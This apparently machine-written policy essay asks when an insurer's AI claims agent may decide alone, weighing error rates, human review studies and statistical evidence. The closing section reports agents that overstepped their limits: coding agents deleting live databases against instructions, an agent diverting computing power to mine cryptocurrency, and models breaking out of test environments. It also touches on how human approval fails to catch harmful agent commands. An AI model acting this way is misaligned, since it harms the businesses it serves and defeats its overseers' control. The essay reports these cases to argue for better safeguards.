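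All the cases were simulations. A doctor at the bedside can notice when a real patient is confused, leaves out an embarrassing symptom, or looks much sicker than the notes suggest, but the physicians in the study had no chance to. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the study did not establish what would happen to patients, and that a hospital study is planned. Until that study has results, the evidence justifies offering doctors MAI-DxO's opinion, and a hospital that misses a lot of diagnoses would probably be negligent to ignore it. The evidence is too weak to justify letting the system treat people alone. Waymo's record is much better evidence for autonomy, because it comes from real streets with nobody at the wheel.

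### Fewer errors, but for whom?

An agent can make fewer mistakes overall and still make new ones. If handlers wrongly refuse 300 households and the agent wrongly refuses 100, some of those 100 may be households that any handler would have paid. Tired handlers make mistakes fairly randomly, while the agent's mistakes might fall mostly on claimants who write poor English or send dark photographs.

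Calibration doesn't prevent this. An agent reviewing two groups of 1,000 claims each might mark 200 as doubtful in one group and 40 in the other. Suppose half the doubtful claims in each group are invalid and all the other claims are valid. A doubtful claim is then equally likely to be invalid in either group, so the agent is well calibrated. Yet it marked 100 of the 900 valid claims in one group as doubtful (11%), and 20 of the 980 in the other (2%).

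Lobel cites COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending, as evidence that algorithms reduce racial bias, but that evidence is far more contested than she allows. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Its developer replied that a given score was equally predictive for both groups. Both were largely right. No imperfect tool can be equal in both respects when underlying reoffending rates differ between groups.

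*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) offers a way to protect people whom a generally accurate rule treats badly. Whoever applies the rule would consider how far it takes account of the individual, how uncertain its prediction is, and how much harm a mistake would do. An insurer could do this by sending a claim to a human handler whenever the AI agent has little data on similar claims and a refusal would leave someone without heating.

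Small samples can also make a group seem worse off under AI when it isn't. In Teoh and colleagues' data, Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, but that figure was based on three crashes. Waymo's much larger count shows an 86% reduction in cyclist injuries.

### Errors that arrive together

An AI system's past error rate can leave out rare, large failures that haven't happened yet. Say the insurer decides 50,000 claims a year, and the agent normally gets 500 of them wrong while handlers would get 700 wrong. Each year there is also a 1 in 20 chance that a bad update causes 5,000 more errors before anyone notices. This adds 250 expected errors a year, for a total of 750, so the agent is slightly worse than the handlers. But there is about a six in seven chance that three years of records would include no such update.

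Nobody knows how likely a bad update is, so the insurer can't just add that risk to the average. The trials and caps in the staged schedule would limit the damage from a bad update.

Shared errors also take away people's second chances. If ten insurers judge applicants independently and each wrongly rejects 5%, nearly everyone can buy a policy somewhere. If all ten use the same model, the same 5% may be unable to buy one anywhere, although no insurer's error rate has changed.

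### Person, machine or both

If an AI system decides better than a person, that doesn't necessarily mean it should work alone, because the two together might do better than either. People who want humans to approve AI decisions often assume they will. Solove and Matsumi (2024) are sceptical of automated decisions about people, but they warn that humans and machines often work badly together and that people tend to review algorithms' output poorly.

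Whether a reviewer helps depends on two numbers. The catch rate is the share of the agent's errors that the reviewer stops. The other is how often the reviewer overturns a decision that was correct. If *e* is the agent's error rate, *c* the catch rate and *w* the share of correct decisions wrongly overturned, the error rate of the two together is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

Suppose handlers working alone get 4% of claims wrong and an agent gets 2% wrong. A handler who reviews the agent's decisions, corrects half its errors and wrongly overturns 0.5% of its correct decisions lowers the error rate to about 1.5%. One who corrects a fifth of the errors and overturns 1% of the correct decisions raises it to about 2.6%, which is better than the handlers alone but worse than the agent alone. If a new model cuts the agent's error rate to 0.2%, even the better reviewer triples it to 0.6%.

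Microsoft's accuracy figures also don't show whether a doctor would add anything to the system. MAI-DxO got 20% of the emergency cases wrong, and the doctors' score of 47% doesn't show whether they got those cases right. If they were right only where the system was also right, a doctor would add nothing. If they were right on all the cases it missed, a doctor and the system could in principle reach 100% together, but someone would have to know which to believe when they disagreed.

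Another way to combine an agent and a human handler is to divide the cases between them. The agent decides when it is confident, and the handler decides the rest without seeing the agent's answer. This removes the handler's temptation to agree with the agent, but it works only if the agent's confidence reliably indicates how likely it is to be right, which is a practical reason to care about calibration.

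### Authority to decide for the public

A law professor who would reach better verdicts than the judge still can't take over the trial. Being good at the job is a reason to appoint someone as a judge, but it doesn't give them a judge's authority. People accept that authority partly because the judge was appointed through a lawful process, has to give reasons, and can be overturned by a higher court.

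Many public decisions also have no agreed right answer to score an AI system against. A council with 50 flats and 600 applicants could use an AI system to predict which families would otherwise become homeless, but the system could not learn from any record whether a family with a baby should come before a disabled pensioner. Someone has to choose, and voters should be able to remove whoever does. Solove and Matsumi worry that automation changes such decisions by favouring whatever is easy to count. Huq, too, accepts that machines may be worse than people at some decisions.

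Lobel and the law professor Cary Coglianese reply that public agencies have a duty to govern well, so they should automate when that achieves public goals better. This argument is persuasive once someone with authority has settled the goals. In Lobel's example of clearing criminal records, legislators have already decided who qualifies, but eligible people miss out because the paperwork is too difficult. A machine that finds and clears every eligible record carries out the law better than a clerk who waits for applications. Sentencing is different because legislators usually leave the judge to weigh punishment, mercy and public safety in each case. Legislators could pass a statute giving that decision to a machine, but they would first have to specify how to weigh these aims, and an official would have to be accountable for the results.

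The insurer has less of a problem here. Its power to decide a claim comes from a contract, and a court can overrule it.

### What this view advises the insurer

Someone who holds this view would start by comparing how well claims are decided by handlers alone, by the agent alone, and by handlers reviewing the agent's decisions. The insurer would use 2,000 old claims for which a panel of senior staff had settled the right answers. The sample should be this large because a gap between six errors and two on 200 claims could be chance, while a gap between 60 and 20 on 2,000 is very unlikely to be. The panel should weigh each error by its harm, counting a wrongly refused boiler repair far more heavily than an £80 underpayment. It should also check which claimants the errors affect.

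Each kind of decision would then go to whichever arrangement did the least harm, counting harm from delay. The agent could therefore end up deciding refusals and reductions, which the other two cautious views mostly leave to handlers. If handlers made the agent's decisions worse, the insurer should stop asking them to approve those decisions and have them investigate claims the agent is unsure about. The insurer would still have to run a live trial first, since old files don't include claimants who argue back.

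In the EU, Article 22 of the GDPR may prevent the insurer from acting on these results even if the agent does much better. The insurer can still use the agent to check every refusal that a handler proposes and send back the ones that look wrong. A person makes the final decision, and some of the 200 extra households from the earlier example get paid.

On this view, senior staff would still decide whether to accuse a claimant of fraud, because the insurer seldom learns for certain whether a suspected claimant was lying and so can't reliably show that the agent judges honesty better than people do. And if handlers do better than the agent on theft claims in the test, they should keep deciding them, even if the agent would be cheaper.

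## Does human review catch the errors?

All four views depend on how well claims handlers review the agent's work. People who want handlers to decide every refusal assume that a handler will notice a bad one. The staged schedule relies on reviewers to measure the agent's error rate. A £6 check is worth paying for only if it stops enough errors, and people who would let AI decide wherever it does better than people suspect that it won't. Recent experiments mostly support that suspicion for the most common form of review, in which a person approves an agent's actions one at a time.

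### One dangerous command

The largest test comes from Anthropic, which ran it before making auto mode the default in its coding agent, Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment, where the agent asked them to approve its commands. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Nothing dangerous ran if they approved the command.

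Testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The automated check that reviews each action in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers stopped about 17% of those that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. The automated check did equally well throughout.

Adding a tester's review to the check would have raised the number of blocked commands only from 937 to 943. Testers approved 800 of the commands that the check blocked. They stopped just six, or about 5%, of the 116 that it missed, compared with nearly 14% of all commands, so people and software tended to miss the same ones.

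The 97% approval rate among Anthropic's customers fits the same pattern. At some point, 62% of them have either used a mode that skips approval requests or turned off requests for shell commands (instructions typed directly to the computer). Yet they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Some of them probably preferred another approach, so that figure doesn't measure how often they catch errors, but it does suggest that people will read a request and disagree when it is worth their attention.

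Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. An AI model judged how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the automatically checked ones.

### How far to trust these figures

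Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, and the testers had nothing of their own at stake. A developer whose own company's database was at risk would probably read more carefully, although people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care too. Unless the position of the dangerous command was random, part of the fall from 17% to 5% could also be because testers who click quickly get through more requests, and so made up more of the group that got that far.

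The comparison of flagged sessions is weaker. Users choose their own mode, and those doing risky work may prefer manual approval. The percentages also depend on how many sessions the monitoring flagged. If it flagged 100 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 1,000 automatic ones, there would be about six harmful sessions per thousand in manual mode (6.3% of 100) and seven in auto mode (2.4% of 300), so auto mode would be no safer.

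The automated check also misses some dangerous actions. Anthropic had reported that auto mode missed 17% of them in real use. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested it on deliberately ambiguous requests and found a considerably higher rate, largely because it did not monitor edits to files. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that people tire of confirming actions, but he notes that the check in the August study still missed 11% of the commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security results. Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

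The gap between 14% and 89% is too wide for these problems to explain. The study is good evidence that people who approve a stream of routine commands miss most of the dangerous ones. It is much weaker evidence that an automated check would catch 89% of errors in another kind of work, such as claims handling.

### Independent tests

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people who knew Python six short programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, and in two it visibly failed a set of checks. In the other two it passed the checks but broke a less obvious requirement or failed in an unusual case. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. In the first round, participants fixed the hidden defect in 10 of 36 tasks. After seeing how their solutions had done, they fixed it in 18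 of 35 in the second round.

Participants rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of the tasks where they missed the defect. Time was a better guide than confidence, since they spent nearly 11 minutes on the tasks where they resolved the defect and under six on the others. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. These groups were tiny, but an insurer choosing reviewers should probably look for knowledge of claims rather than experience with AI.

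A visible failure seemed to make participants more alert, but only briefly. They fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 tasks that came immediately after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group had to approve or block each action, and blocked 60% of the overreaching ones. Some of their approvals reflected personal preference. For example, 30 of the 34 people in that group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that action, the group blocked 68%.

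In a second group, an AI model let some actions through and referred the doubtful ones to the person. It referred all seven unrequested actions, but people approved them 46% of the time. A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. Participants in all three groups reported a similarly high sense of control.

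| Study | Reviewers | Errors to find | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One dangerous command per session | 14% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people who knew Python | Two hidden defects in six tasks | 28%, then 51% after feedback |
| Yan | 34 people approving every action | Seven unrequested actions in 18 | 60% |

The studies differ in many ways, but people did best where errors were common. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found a similar pattern in visual search. People looking for objects in cluttered pictures missed 7% of them when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. If reviewing claims is similar, reviewers will miss a larger share of an agent's errors as the agent improves, because they will rarely see it fail. A handler who meets one wrongful refusal in 50 is closer to Anthropic's testers than to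 Yan's participants, and a wrongful refusal with a well-written explanation is much harder to spot than a command to delete a database.

### An old problem

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating the routine part of a job leaves people with the rare, difficult cases and takes away the practice that would have prepared them. Green (2022) examined 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them, and that the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable. He would require an agency to produce evidence that its form of oversight works before relying on it.

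Experiments on people working with algorithms are a little more encouraging. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 such experiments and found that a person and an AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. But the pair tended to do better than either alone when the person was better than the AI. An insurer should therefore expect more from human review when its handlers are better than the agent at theft claims than when the agent is better.

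In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make the most pessimistic argument, that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that people who approve one harmless request after another stop reading them, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. They also argue that people gradually lose their skills when they review an agent's work but do none of it themselves.

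Evidence about attention is strong, but evidence about skill is thinner. Much of what Mitchell and colleagues cite concerns people who use AI to do their work, such as students writing essays with a chatbot, rather than people who review an agent's decisions. A more relevant study, by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), looked at colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of them before the centres introduced an AI tool that highlights such growths, and in 22% afterwards. The patients may have differed between the two periods, so the tool may not explain the whole fall. But such a large drop among specialists within months should worry anyone who plans to keep a few handlers in reserve.

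Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns documents for someone to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that someone must authorise. The study by Dissanayake and colleagues gives the objection some support, because participants nearly doubled their catch rate in the second round, after seeing their results once. Reviewers in offices, however, are seldom told which of the decisions they approved were wrong.

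Approvals from tired reviewers can also mislead anyone who relies on them as evidence. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that repeated approval may reflect habit or deadlines instead of growing trust. A tool that used past approvals to decide when to stop asking could treat approvals given out of fatigue as permission. Mitchell and colleagues add that if a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that people approve without thinking.

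### When more review means less safety

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simple model to show how asking a person to approve more actions could let more dangerous ones through. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until they have reviewed *C* requests, which is their capacity. After that, each further request lowers the chance of a catch by two percentage points, until it reaches 20%. After *n* requests, the chance is

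max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

Turan applied this to 125 coding actions he had labelled by hand, choosing mostly difficult cases. An AI model scored how risky each action was, and the actions above a threshold went to the reviewer. With a capacity of 25, the best threshold sent 64% of actions to the reviewer, and 42% of the dangerous ones got through. When every action went to the reviewer, 57% got through. With a capacity of 50, the best threshold sent 72%, and 22% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 39% when every action was sent.

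Turan's study had no human participants. Turan assumed that reviewers tire, and acknowledges that the result follows from that assumption. A decline is plausible, since Anthropic's testers got worse as their sessions went on, but they started at about 17%, not 100%. Nobody has yet fitted the curve to real reviewers of agents.

The model also works only if the system can identify which decisions are risky. Suppose the insurer's agent proposes 200 refusals a day, of which ten are wrong. A handler who rushes through all 200 catches one of the ten errors. A handler who reads only 20 files, but reads them properly, catches 60% of the errors in them. If the agent picks out 20 doubtful files that contain five of the errors, the handler catches three, which is better than rushing through all 200. If the 20 files are chosen at random, they contain one error on average and the handler catches an average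 of 0.6, which is worse.

### Approval that a court may disregard

Uber used software to detect possible fraud by its drivers, and said that a specialist team investigated every alert before deactivating anyone's account. According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making*, two members of the team had to agree, and the district court accepted this as meaningful human intervention. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers* (2023) explains that Uber failed to show that the team did much more than perform "a purely symbolic act". Fountain Court Chambers (2023) reports that the decisions therefore counted as solely automated, so Article 22 of the GDPR applied.

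British regulators take a similar view. The test in ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* is whether a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Most of the employers ICO spoke to thought their recruitment software only supported decisions. In ICO's example, a tool marks job applicants red, amber or green, and a manager reads the green applications but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though the manager clicked the button and had been trained to review every score. The insurer's refusals would also count as solely automated if a handler studied the large payments but only skimmed the refusals.

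The ICO lets employers either have people properly review every candidate or openly automate the decision with the legal safeguards. A British insurer has much the same choice, and openly automating some refusals may be safer than paying people to approve them without real review. The law firm Burges Salmon warns in *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* that reviewers will struggle to oversee an AI agent's whole process independently and to produce evidence that they intervened meaningfully.

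In a similar dispute in the United States, patients allege that doctors at the health insurer Cigna used an algorithm called PxDx to refuse more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California, in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), held that three patients could not challenge the use of PxDx, because Cigna had produced evidence that it hadn't processed their claims with it. Thomson Reuters' *Challenge to Use of Automated Algorithm in Benefit Decisions Allowed to Proceed* reports that the claims for unpaid benefits also had a problem, because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. But the court allowed the challenge to the algorithm to proceed. As Courthouse News points out, a ruling at this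 stage does not decide who is right, and the *Joint Stipulation* (2026) shows that the parties were still arranging the timetable for evidence in August 2026. If the case gets to trial, Cigna will find it hard to justify an average of 1.2 seconds per request to patients whose policies promised review by a doctor.

An insurer would do better to record how long its handlers spend on each file and act on that record, because Uber lost its case for lack of evidence.

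Nominal review can also leave a handler taking the blame for a system they barely controlled, like the safety driver in Uber's test car. If people working under the same conditions miss most errors, one missed error is weak evidence that the handler was careless and better evidence that the insurer designed the job badly. An insurer that knows how often its reviewers catch errors and still relies on them has less excuse than they do. Before disciplining a handler, the insurer should find out how many of their colleagues would have caught the same error.

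### Forms of review that work better

Giving reviewers a clearer display has not solved the problem so far. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of an agent that browses the web. In the first, users asked the agent how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer despite the user's review. The researchers then built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident when they missed an error.

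A reviewer can't judge an action they don't understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had approved everything in advance. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. An insurance reviewer would face the same problem if the screen showed "apply exclusion 4(b)" instead of "refuse £6,200 for the kitchen floor because the leak was gradual".

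Asking reviewers for fewer, larger decisions looks more promising. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists alternatives to approving each action, including reviewing the whole plan, warning people before irreversible actions, and letting them change a proposal instead of only accepting or rejecting it. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people take this kind of review more seriously. But an agent may not follow its plan. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that some treated passing tests as a guarantee of correct code. Mitchell and colleagues, citing the same interviews, report that developers also treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do. Someone therefore needs to compare the plan with the log afterwards, and software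 can do much of that.

Reviewers can also decide before they see the agent's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that designs that made people think first, for instance by asking for their own answer, reduced reliance on wrong AI suggestions more than explanations did. People liked those designs least. The insurer saves no time if a handler decides every claim from scratch, so this method suits a random sample of claims and the refusals that could do the most harm.

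Agents that are about equally accurate can need very different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy when working alone differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one system needed people to review 39% of its work and the other needed 30%. A buyer who compared only their accuracy would have missed the difference in staff costs.

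Planted errors are probably the most useful addition. Airports already insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners alert and measure how many they catch. An insurer could do the same with wrongful refusals, as long as it stopped them before any letter reached a claimant. It would learn what share its handlers catch, and they would see errors more often and find out quickly when they missed one. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that people may start working to score well on it. If bonuses depend on catching planted errors, handlers will learn to recognise the plants. It would be better to respond to a miss with a break or more training.

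Mitchell and colleagues also recommend organisational changes. Reviewers would rotate between tasks and regularly decide claims without the agent, nobody would approve a claim if they gained from the approval, and targets would not reward speed alone. These changes are sensible and mostly cheap, but nobody has shown how much they increase the share of AI agents' errors that reviewers catch. The case for regular unaided work is the strongest, because it also maintains the skills the insurer would need if it had to switch the agent off.

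### An experiment that could settle it

None of these studies followed professionals doing their own jobs for months, with real customers affected by the result. An insurer could run that study by randomly assigning 40 handlers to two groups of 20. One group would approve the agent's refusals one at a time, as most companies would arrange it. The other group would record its own decisions on the riskiest refusals before seeing the agent's, and review the rest in batches. It would also decide some claims each week without the agent and hear about every planted error it missed.

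Each handler in both groups would get one planted wrongful refusal a fortnight for six months, for a total of about 260 per group. If all handlers were equally good, about 120 per group would be enough to distinguish a 15% catch rate from a 30% one. Because handlers differ, the insurer should plan for at least twice as many. A panel that didn't know which group a file came from would also re-decide a sample of real claims, to count the correct decisions that handlers overturned. All handlers would decide a set of old claims unaided at the start and the end, so that the insurer could measure any loss of skill.

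If the second group still caught more than half of the planted errors in the sixth month, without overturning many more correct decisions, there would be a workable way for handlers to decide refusals. If both groups' catch rates fell to around 10%, handler approval would be a poor reason to trust a refusal. The insurer would then have to rely on automated checks, later audits and easy appeals, or stop using the agent for refusals.

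## How much evidence is enough, and is it worth waiting for?

If handlers who approve the agent's decisions catch few of its errors, the insurer has to rely more on the agent's record. Suppose the agent has paid 300 claims in a trial and every payment went to the right person. Managers want to know how often the agent is likely to pay the wrong person, and whether they would learn enough from three more months of testing to justify the wait.

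### What a clean record proves

An agent that fails at a rate *p* will complete *n* independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a failure rate of 1%, it would complete 300 trials without a failure only about 5% of the time, so after seeing such a run it is reasonable to think the true rate is probably below 1%. More generally, after *n* trials with no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. This is called the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

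Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons at a time when keyhole surgery was spreading and some of them claimed to have had no deaths at all. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death could still have a true death rate of 3%. The rule works for more than about 30 trials, and it makes rare failures very expensive to rule out:

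| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at 50 payments a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 6 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 2 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 20 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 16 years |

These figures assume that somebody notices every failure. If reviewers notice only a share *c* of them, the limit rises to 3/(*cn*). If they catch half of the errors, 300 apparently clean decisions show only that the error rate is below 2%. If they catch only 14%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers stopped, the limit is about 7%. When reviewers miss a payment to the wrong person, it is usually discovered anyway because the right person complains. A wrongful reduction may go unnoticed, so a clean record on reductions is much weaker evidence.

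An agent that fails once may still meet the target, but showing that it does takes more trials. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests software that controls simulated robots, calculates how many trials would show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence: 45 if none fail, 77 if one does and 105 if two do. For the insurer's target of 1 in 10,000, at 95% confidence, one failure raises the requirement from 30,000 trials to about 47,000. If managers keep adding trials after every failure until the figures look good, they will approve some agents that don't meet the target.

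Short tests also pass many bad systems. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026) describes an exam for robot skills, such as hanging up a mug, in which a skill had to succeed in at least 95 of 100 attempts without once triggering a safety stop. A skill that triggers a stop in 1% of attempts has a 37% chance of getting through 100 attempts without one. The researchers gave four borderline skills another 300 attempts each. All four succeeded 96% or 97% of the time, but some almost never triggered a safety stop, while others did so in 3% to 4% of attempts, a difference the success rate alone would not have shown.

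Decision-makers can also be too cautious with these numbers. The rule gives an upper limit, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such a limit as the best estimate can lead to bad decisions later. Suppose the insurer's handlers send 0.5% of payments to the wrong person. An insurer that reads "below 1%" as "1%" would reject the agent after its 300 clean payments. But if every failure rate seemed equally likely before the trial, the best estimate afterwards is about 0.3%, and the agent has a 78% chance of being more accurate than the handlers.

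### What breaks the inference

The rule of three applies to one fixed system doing one kind of work. If the developer replaces the model every 200 days, the insurer's count of clean payments starts again each time, and at 50 payments a day it will never reach 30,000.

New conditions cause a similar problem. An agent that has paid 3,000 burst-pipe claims in a mild spring hasn't been tested in a hard frost, when desperate households send bad photographs and invoices from unfamiliar plumbers.

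The trials also have to be independent. If 3,000 claims come from the same storm and all depend on the same clause, the agent will probably read the clause the same way each time, whether right or wrong, so the claims are closer to one trial than to 3,000.

The inference is weakest under deliberate attack, because the attacker chooses the cases. The agent's failure rate on honest claims is a poor guide to its failure rate on claims designed to fool it. The attacker can also keep trying. Even if the agent fell for only 1% of fraudulent claims, someone who submitted 200 of them would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) makes a related point about tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task with many stages, such as setting up its own computing infrastructure. Testers often start the agent at each stage and give it a few attempts.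 If it fails them all, the testers have learned something about single attempts, but much less about what an agent could do if it could retry for weeks and keep its progress.

A deployer should therefore ask what a developer measured to get "0%". *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compared developers' published zero and near-zero results and found that they counted different things. One came from repeated runs of a single task, while another counted tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each. If a developer doesn't report the number of trials, a zero could come from ten trials or ten thousand, and it might be a small number rounded down.

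Trying to make an agent fail usually produces evidence faster than waiting for it to fail. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 520 trials without a failure barely distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 2,000, because the worse system would get through all of them 59% of the time and the better one 77%. But suppose skilled testers can provoke a failure in 90% of unsafe systems and only 10% of safe ones. If they try once and don't succeed, that attempt provides about as much evidence of safety as 4,400 ordinary trials without a failure. The 90% and 10% are illustrative, and real testers would have to measure their own rates on systems already known to be safe or unsafe.

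The insurer could test its agent with two claimants who have the same name and similar account numbers, or with an invoice containing hidden instructions. Passing would be good evidence that the agent can handle those tricks, but only weak evidence that it can handle others nobody thought to test. More tests of the same kind also add little evidence if the agent can detect that it is being tested.

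### Right once or right every time

Benchmarks have a different weakness. Most of them report how often a model is right on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 groups of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but they answered all four variants correctly four times each in an average of 86% of the groups.

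GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5.5 also widened, from about 7 percentage points on a single try to 29 points on consistency. A buyer who saw only the single-try results might have chosen the cheaper model and regretted it.

If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The top models did much better because their mistakes cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try, and the rest from questions that it sometimes got right. An insurer can find the consistent mistakes by testing many different claims once each, but it has to run the same claim several times to find the occasional ones.

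Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the 86% doesn't estimate how agents do in ordinary work. Individual volunteers, working without a calculator or other tools, got 91% of the original questions right, which is below the best models' single-try scores. Nobody tested whether the same person would be right 16 times. Still, 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading images, and a household insurer decides many claims from photographs.

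The system in use can also easily differ from the one that was tested. While the study was under way, Google withdrew Gemini 3.5 Flash and sent requests for it to a newer model. GPT-6.2 Astra's consistency score fell from 92% to 74% when its reasoning effort was set to low, so an insurer that tests an agent at a higher, more expensive setting has not established how consistent it will be at a cheaper one. On one spatial question, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which is a reason not to count a second model's agreement as independent confirmation.

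In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on longer tasks, using 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on each task, and also reworded the instructions and made some of the tools fail. Accuracy rose a lot over that period, but reliability improved only slightly. In simulated airline customer service, the models' most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

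These results come from only two benchmarks, one of which had just 26 usable tasks, and stronger models have appeared since. The newest models in the study also broke the rules much less often than the older ones. But the finding about wrong amounts should interest any company that wants an agent to make payments. Ordinary software can check a payment against the invoice and the policy limit without the fatigue that affects a claims handler.

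Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may make a useful assistant but a bad autonomous system. They call the person who approves an assistant's output a "reliability backstop". But people miss many errors when they approve a stream of routine actions, so an insurer shouldn't assume that a handler's approval makes such an agent reliable.

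### Failures in use

In late April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its login credentials. According to the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume instead of stopping to ask for help. The deletion took nine seconds and disrupted PocketOS and its customers for 30 hours.

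Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, reports that PocketOS had told the agent not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. But the agent's permissions allowed such commands. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* (2026) describes how an access token with broad permissions let the agent reach the live system from the test environment. The hosting company, Railway, let a single call delete a volume without asking for confirmation, and it kept the backups on the same volume as the data. PocketOS had to rebuild what it could by hand.

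Any of three cheap measures would have prevented the loss or made it much smaller: a token that worked only in the test environment, a confirmation step the agent couldn't complete by itself, or a backup stored elsewhere. None would have required a better model. Rabanser and colleagues mention a similar accident in 2025, when an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite being told not to. Instructions reduce the chance of a bad action, but a deployer can rely much more on permissions that make the action impossible.

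IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) cites the PocketOS deletion alongside an agent that started diverting computing power to mine cryptocurrency. The direct harm from that kind of diversion is wasted computing, which grows until somebody notices. A spending cap with an automatic cut-off would limit the waste, as would blocking connections to outside networks that the task doesn't need.

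Testing can also do damage. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, recalls that AI models have broken out of their test environments and hacked outside platforms, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. A small trial limits the damage only if the agent stays within it, so the insurer should check that its trial agent can't reach the live payment system by some other route.

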